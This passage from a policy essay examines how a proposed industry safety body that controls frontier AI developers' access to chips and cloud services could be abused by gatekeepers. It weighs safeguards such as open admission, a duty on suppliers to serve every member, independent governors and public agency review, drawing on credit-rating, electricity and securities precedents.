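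## The power the rule gives to gatekeepers, and how to limit it

A gatekeeper is anyone whose decision can shut a developer out. Under the rule, the gatekeepers would be the body's leading members, the cloud and chip firms, and government officials. Each additional supplier that applies the rule makes it harder to avoid and gives more power to whoever decides which developers are in good standing. If every large supplier took part, a wrongful suspension could ruin a company.

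Suppose Calder Labs has kept every rule and is about to overtake two larger members. The larger members' representatives could propose a new test that their own models already pass, with a deadline in the middle of Calder's next training run. Calder's cloud provider, which sells a competing model, could decide that Calder's ownership papers need another month of checks. An official whom Calder's chief executive has criticized could ask the safety body why it still lists the company. Each could give a safety reason, possibly a good one, so this kind of abuse is hard to prove.

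### Developers, suppliers and investors

Some companies, such as Google, would help to write the body's rules as members and then apply them to their competitors as cloud providers. Many suppliers also own part of a developer. Aicentral's newsletter article on antitrust law, *The “Safety” Cartel*, reports that Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, with rights to its intellectual property through 2032 and a share of its revenue through 2030. The article also reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

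| Company | Its own models | What it supplies to developers | Investments in other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI | Cloud services | Roughly 27% of OpenAI; up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic |
| Google | Gemini | Cloud services and TPUs | About 14% of Anthropic in early 2025; bought into SpaceX in 2015 |
| Amazon | Nova | Cloud services and its own chips | A large stake in Anthropic; up to $50 billion promised to OpenAI |
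| SpaceX | Grok | The Colossus 1 data centre, for Anthropic | Owns xAI and the coding company Cursor |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Chips | Up to $10 billion promised to Anthropic and $30 billion to OpenAI |

As the section on cloud providers explained, a provider that owns 10% of a $100 billion developer has a reason to ignore that developer's suspension. It also has a reason to be strict with the developer's rivals. If a rival's suspension made the developer worth 2% more, the provider would gain $200 million, more than the $140 million rent for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

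Shared ownership could also affect votes inside the body. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all invested in Anthropic or promised to, so a decision that harmed Anthropic could cost them money. Fewer board members would have a financial reason to support a new developer without such investors.

### Cohere's objection

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objects to this kind of power in his "cartel" complaint. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, posted on 13 September 2026, he agrees that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but disputes who should write them. He argues that a few dominant Silicon Valley companies are using fear to obtain an exemption from competition law, and that they would then set safety standards for the whole world and decide how fast the technology advances.

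Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it gave three rating agencies an official status, but it never published criteria that would let another firm earn it. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later still only three agencies had this status, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The second precedent is from 1985, when European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who was qualified to sell and repair them.

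The SEC recognized a few more rating agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, but mergers brought the number back to three. The secret criteria for recognition kept competitors out, while payment by the issuers probably did more to make the ratings too generous. A safety body could therefore admit every qualified developer and still be too lenient with the firms that fund it.

Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument, because Cohere sells AI to customers who worry about depending on a few American suppliers. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave that warning in June. But he does not want to leave safety to AI companies, including Cohere. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he told a summit in Toronto that solutions would come from the public and government,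 in consultation with industry. He also praised Trump for opposing self-regulation. Two weeks later, according to Khan's *Slippery slop*, Trump sat with the heads of the AI companies and promised "tremendous self-regulation".

One safety group already gives its members something valuable that outsiders don't get, though on a small scale. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure, and only members of the consortium have access to Mythos Preview. aicentral cites an argument that this could violate the Sherman Act. American companies have lacked official guidance on such collaborations since December 2024, when the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines. In early 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement.

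### The cost of joining for a smaller firm

Thomas had answered the general objection in April, before Gomez made his charge. He argued that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in compute, so compliance costs are "not a meaningful moat" against new competitors. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) repeats the point and adds that start-ups developing new models should belong to the body so that it represents their interests.

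This is convincing for a company like OpenAI. Suppose membership costs $30 million a year. That covers the $10 million fee assumed earlier and 20 specialists to run the required tests, at $1 million each, which is Thomas's benchmark for good AI engineers. For a developer with a $5 billion training run, this is 0.6% of the cost of compute. But Thomas also proposes 10²⁶ FLOP as the initial threshold for membership, and a run of that size costs $140 million at the prices assumed earlier. For a developer that had only just reached the threshold, membership would add 21% to the cost of compute.

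The threshold would also make costs jump suddenly. A developer planning a run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would pay $126 million for compute and would not have to join. At 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would pay $154 million for compute and $30 million for membership, spending 46% more money for 22% more compute. Some firms might deliberately stay below the threshold, which would benefit the members above it.

Cohere's finances give an idea of what such a company can afford. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the German retail company Schwarz Group had committed $600 million in future financing as Cohere formed an alliance with the start-up Aleph Alpha. Three years of membership would take 15% of that. A company that spent the $600 million evenly over two years would also spend $25 million on salaries, rent and chips during a 30-day wait for permission to release a model.

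Charging in proportion to compute would solve part of the problem. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on compute providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. A levy of 0.2% would raise $10 million from a $5 billion training run but only $280,000 from a $140 million one. The cost of specialists is harder to reduce, though the body could do the tests itself for developers near the threshold.

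Gomez's main complaint is about control, and the reply about costs does not answer it. A developer that can afford the fee may still face a rule designed to delay it. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when, or whether, a rival's model passes it. If access to chips depended on membership, the company could also influence whether the rival gets them. Thomas accepts that existing members would want to set the membership threshold to their own advantage, and would have the government agency that supervises the body set it instead.

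His design creates another difficulty for Cohere, because foreign developers must follow the rules but can't join, partly because foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. He compares this to foreign companies that list shares on American exchanges under rules they didn't help write. The comparison works for a law that governs developers' conduct. But if suppliers could deal only with members, Cohere would lose American chips and cloud services as soon as it crossed the threshold, however safe its models were. The register would therefore need a separate list of foreign developers that had met the same requirements.

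### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American officials shut a developer out of government work in 2026 without the involvement of any safety body. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to remove these two limits, Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic received a letter confirming the designation on 4 March.

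The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. They let officials exclude a supplier if, for example, an adversary could use its products to sabotage or spy on government systems. Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic read the formal letter more narrowly, as a ban on using Claude in work for the Pentagon. Microsoft, Google and Amazon agreed that they could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon.

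Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March and said it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation under the first law. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. But on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. Even so, Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and GSA signed its discount agreement with the company in October.

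The case shows that officials can use a power for something other than its original purpose. The two laws were about sabotage, but the dispute was about contract terms. Officials could similarly press a safety body to suspend a developer over a political disagreement, and the suspension would then affect its chips and cloud services as well as its government contracts. The three cloud firms' behaviour is a little more encouraging, since they did not extend the ban beyond what they thought the law required. However, they all had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and a developer they had not invested in might have received less careful legal advice.

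Judge Lin issued the first ruling 22 days after the letter. That is quick for a court, but the frontier training run in the earlier example took only 17 days, so a developer that lost its chips would need a faster hearing than Anthropic got. The case didn't involve a private body, so it provides no direct evidence about whether one would give in to such pressure.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

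In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. According to Thomas, the department forced the company to disable Claude Fable 5 after its release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the department cited national security risks, and that the White House reportedly also pressured OpenAI to hold back a forthcoming model. The government dropped both restrictions within weeks, after informal talks.

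Export controls normally concern foreign users. But a company that can't reliably tell which users are foreign may have to close a service to everyone, so power over exports can become power over domestic sales. The restriction also affected other countries. Gomez (2026) wrote on 17 June that the sudden restriction had exposed how dangerously dependent nations were on a handful of big technology companies.

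Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation". They consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. A negotiated end to the dispute also gives the next developer little guidance on what it may release. These are reasons to prefer a body with published rules, written charges and a right of appeal. Thomas makes the same argument when he describes the alternative to a well-designed body as episodic and reactive government action.

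Such a body might have been too slow, though. In the example of Calder's suspension, a developer's existing services continue for weeks while it defends itself. Someone who believed Fable 5 was dangerous would not have wanted to wait that long. There will probably always be a case for an emergency power to withdraw a model already in use, and the government should hold it. The law could limit each emergency order to perhaps 14 days unless a court extended it, and require officials to give the developer their reasons in writing.

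### OpenAI and Cursor

A private company can cut off a customer more easily than the government can. SpaceX, which develops Grok and competes directly with OpenAI, bought Cursor, a maker of AI software for programmers. After the purchase, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models on 12 November, 76 days later.

A supplier acting alone can refuse a customer without a statute or a hearing. Suppliers might therefore willingly enforce a membership rule when it hurts a competitor, even if they are reluctant to enforce it against a good customer. If the rule also let them refuse anyone whose ownership seemed unclear, they could present a commercial decision as a safety check.

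But OpenAI was withdrawing a finished model that has several substitutes, and Cursor's new owner has its own models and data centres. A small developer that could not rent 32,000 chips from any large cloud firm would be in much more trouble. The case is better evidence of how suppliers treat their competitors than of how much damage a refusal under an access condition would do.

### A right to join

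The first protection against the body's leading members is a right to join. The body would publish its requirements, admit any developer that met them, and decide each application within, say, 60 days. If it refused, it would have to give reasons, and the applicant could appeal. An applicant that had submitted its documents should be able to keep buying chips until the decision. Otherwise, the body could harm the applicant by delaying.

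Congress opened admission to the official class of credit rating agencies in 2006, when it replaced the SEC's informal choices with a public registration process. About ten agencies now have the official status, but the original three still issue more than 90% of the ratings. Open admission could do more for competition in AI, because a new developer would need good standing only to buy chips and would not have to persuade customers that its certificate is as good as OpenAI's.

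Existing members could still write requirements that entrants can't meet. They might demand three years of published safety reports, which would shut out any company less than three years old. Requirements should therefore need the supervising agency's approval, and the agency should reject any that depend on a developer's age, size or nationality without a clear safety reason. Members and applicants should also get the same amount of time to comply with new requirements.

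### A duty on suppliers to serve every member

The right to join is worth little if a cloud firm can still refuse to serve a member. A duty of non-discrimination would require large suppliers to serve any member in good standing on published terms, charge the same price for the same order, and explain refusals in writing. They could turn away customers that failed to pay or attacked their systems. If they thought a member was dangerous, they would report it to the body rather than decide for themselves whether to serve it.

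Electricity regulators have dealt with a similar conflict of interest. Many American utilities owned both power stations and the lines that rival power stations needed to reach customers. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered these utilities to give rivals access to the lines on the same terms they gave themselves. By 1999 the commission had concluded that utilities could still favour their own power stations in less obvious ways, so it encouraged them to let independent organizations operate the lines.

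For AI chips, waiting time may matter more than price. A provider could truthfully tell Calder that 32,000 chips will be available in six months, then give its own laboratory 50,000 chips next week. To prevent this, the duty would have to put the provider's laboratory in the same queue as everyone else. Google would have good reason to object, because it built its data centres partly for its own research. A more acceptable rule might reserve a fixed portion of new capacity, perhaps 20%, for developers in which the provider owns no shares. An outside auditor could check the queue along with the usage records.

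Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, suggests that lawmakers go further and consider breaking up the AI giants, to prevent the conflicts that arise when one company controls a technology, its inputs and its distribution. A break-up would remove the incentive, while a duty to serve only makes it harder to act on. But a break-up could take many years of litigation, and an access condition is supposed to work sooner.

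A duty to serve would also raise the value of membership itself (*b* in the first section), because members would have a right to buy compute that no developer has today. Start-ups would gain the most, since they are usually served last during a shortage. Because it makes membership more attractive, the duty is probably the most useful of the safeguards, though it would need a statute.

### An independent majority on the board

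Thomas's July design replaces the seat for every member firm with a smaller number of elected industry governors, so that no company is sure of a seat and adding independent governors doesn't make the board too large. The independent governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member, should outnumber the industry governors by two or three. FINRA currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas expects independent governors to resist both politically motivated officials and voting blocs of companies that own shares in one another. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

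On a board like FINRA's, the ten industry governors would need the votes of at least two independents to pass a rule against an entrant. That gives entrants some protection, but much depends on how the independents are chosen. Thomas would require each candidate to win majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, so that the industry respects whoever is chosen. Five of the ten industry governors could then block any candidate they thought would be too strict. It would be safer to let the independent governors fill a seat alone if the two sides had not agreed within three months.

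The Council on Foreign Relations is more sceptical about what boards can do. Its July 2026 article describes "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. A governor might hope for a job at a member firm, for example. Members could also influence the body without controlling the board, because they provide its money and many of its experts.

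### Keeping rules, tests and money apart

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, want to divide the work among different organizations. They separate three functions, each with its own source of money:

- One group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using only money from outside the industry.
- The AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering organization such as MLCommons could build and maintain.
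- Independent institutions would test the models. The research organization RAND, for instance, could contribute experience with classified work, and the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology could contribute expertise in civil rights.

Developers would promise money and access to their models in a single multi-year agreement, so that none could quietly withdraw one while continuing to provide the other. The access would include models they use internally but have not released. The design also reserves seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. A small group with security clearances could pass on intelligence about threats but would not write the tests.

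This would make it much harder for a member to use the rules against Calder, because the member would have to influence the group that wrote the standard and then the separate institution that applied it. But the arrangement would also be slower. If a new kind of cyberattack appeared, the groups might have to agree on a new definition, build a tool and train the testers. Thomas would keep these jobs inside one body so that it could respond more quickly, with different staff to design tests and to enforce rules.

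They also disagree about how to fund the body. Thomas does not want it to depend on Congress for its budget, which rules out the most obvious source of money outside the industry. His proposed levy on compute providers is a reasonable compromise if a statute fixes the rate, because no company could then threaten to stop paying. The money would still come from the industry, so the levy would not satisfy the strict version of the separation.

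An access condition adds a new job, which is deciding which developers lose good standing. This job should not go to the people who help developers learn from their mistakes. Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) credits the success of the nuclear industry's institute, INPO, partly to its focus on learning about risks, with binding rules and penalties handled separately. The writer sits on INPO's advisory board. The separation was incomplete, because the insurer NEIL wanted to hear about the worst grades and suspensions, though it made its own decisions. If a developer could lose access to chips by reporting an accident to the safety body, its engineers would have a strong reason to keep quiet. A confidential reporting system should therefore have its own staff, and a developer that reports a problem promptly should not lose its standing for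 that problem alone unless it refuses to fix it.

### Steele's argument and agency review

Some critics think that no arrangement inside a private body is enough. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations could be one piece of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few existing companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants democratic oversight that involves workers and civil society instead of self-regulation. Both wrote for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. A similar complaint comes from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier article in the same paper that called these organizations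 opaque and unaccountable private bodies with powers that belong in government, but says that one may be the best option for AI.

A case from finance supports Steele's position. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' self-regulatory organization, a forerunner of FINRA, had not stopped the practice. Thomas notes that the SEC then required more outsiders on the organization's board, and he takes this as a sign that the model can improve after mistakes. But the correction depended on outside researchers who found the problem and a public agency that could impose a remedy.

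Applied to an access condition, Steele's argument can sensibly be read to mean that the private body may write technical rules and inspect its members, but a public authority should take responsibility for cutting off a company's supplies. The body could order the short pause in the Calder example by itself, but the supervising agency would have to confirm any longer suspension within a few days. The agency could also reverse a refusal to admit a developer, which would give entrants a decision-maker that does not compete with them.

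The Cato Institute doubts that such a division of work would stay clear, given the history of securities self-regulation. If the agency examined every decision closely, the private body would lose much of the speed that justified it, but a review that approved everything would protect nobody. Limiting full review to admissions and long suspensions would keep the number of cases small, especially with only a dozen members.

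A harder problem is that the agency is itself a gatekeeper. Thomas explains that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so any supervisor will be subject to political control. He would let the agency edit the body's rules only on listed subjects, require public comment and a reasoned basis, and let courts review disputes. It would be wise to also require the agency to convince a court before it suspends a developer that the body has cleared, except in an emergency.

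Thomas's plan for the period before Congress acts would lack these limits. He suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust law. The developers would write guidelines for tests, CAISI would approve them, and agencies could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. This would quickly create a standards condition, but the same administration would approve the standards and decide on the contracts. After the dispute with Anthropic, a developer might reasonably want stronger protection before relying on this arrangement.

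### More than one body, and an expiry date

If developers could choose between two recognized bodies, neither could shut a company out by itself. But competition could also make the bodies less strict. When the credit rating agency Fitch took market share from its two larger competitors, their ratings became higher and less useful for predicting defaults, according to the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn. Safety bodies that depend on fees from the firms they judge would have the same temptation to be lenient.

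The small number of developers makes this worse. A single body with a dozen members of equal size would lose a twelfth of its fees if one left. If there were two bodies with six members each, the one losing a member would lose a sixth, and a developer could threaten to move to the other body. A common minimum standard and a ban on switching during an investigation would help. But one body with a public alternative, like the finding from CAISI in the specimen contract clause, would probably give developers most of the protection that competing bodies would, with less risk to safety.

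An expiry date would make Congress reconsider the rule after a few years, when it would know whether the body had admitted entrants fairly. But if the period is too short, developers might wait for the rule to end rather than join. In one of the leakage examples, a developer saved $26 million a year by joining. If it also had to spend $60 million once to prepare for membership, it would need about two years and four months to recover that cost. A five-year limit would leave enough time for that, and Congress could require a public review after three years.

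The European carmakers' exemption also had an expiry date, but when it ran out in 1995, the European Commission replaced it with a similar one, and independent repair shops waited until 2002 for a major reform. Members of an AI body would likewise use lawyers and many arguments to defend their advantages when the rule came up for renewal. The law should therefore require the body to publish every year how many developers applied, how long they waited, which suppliers refused them and how many suspensions the agency reversed.
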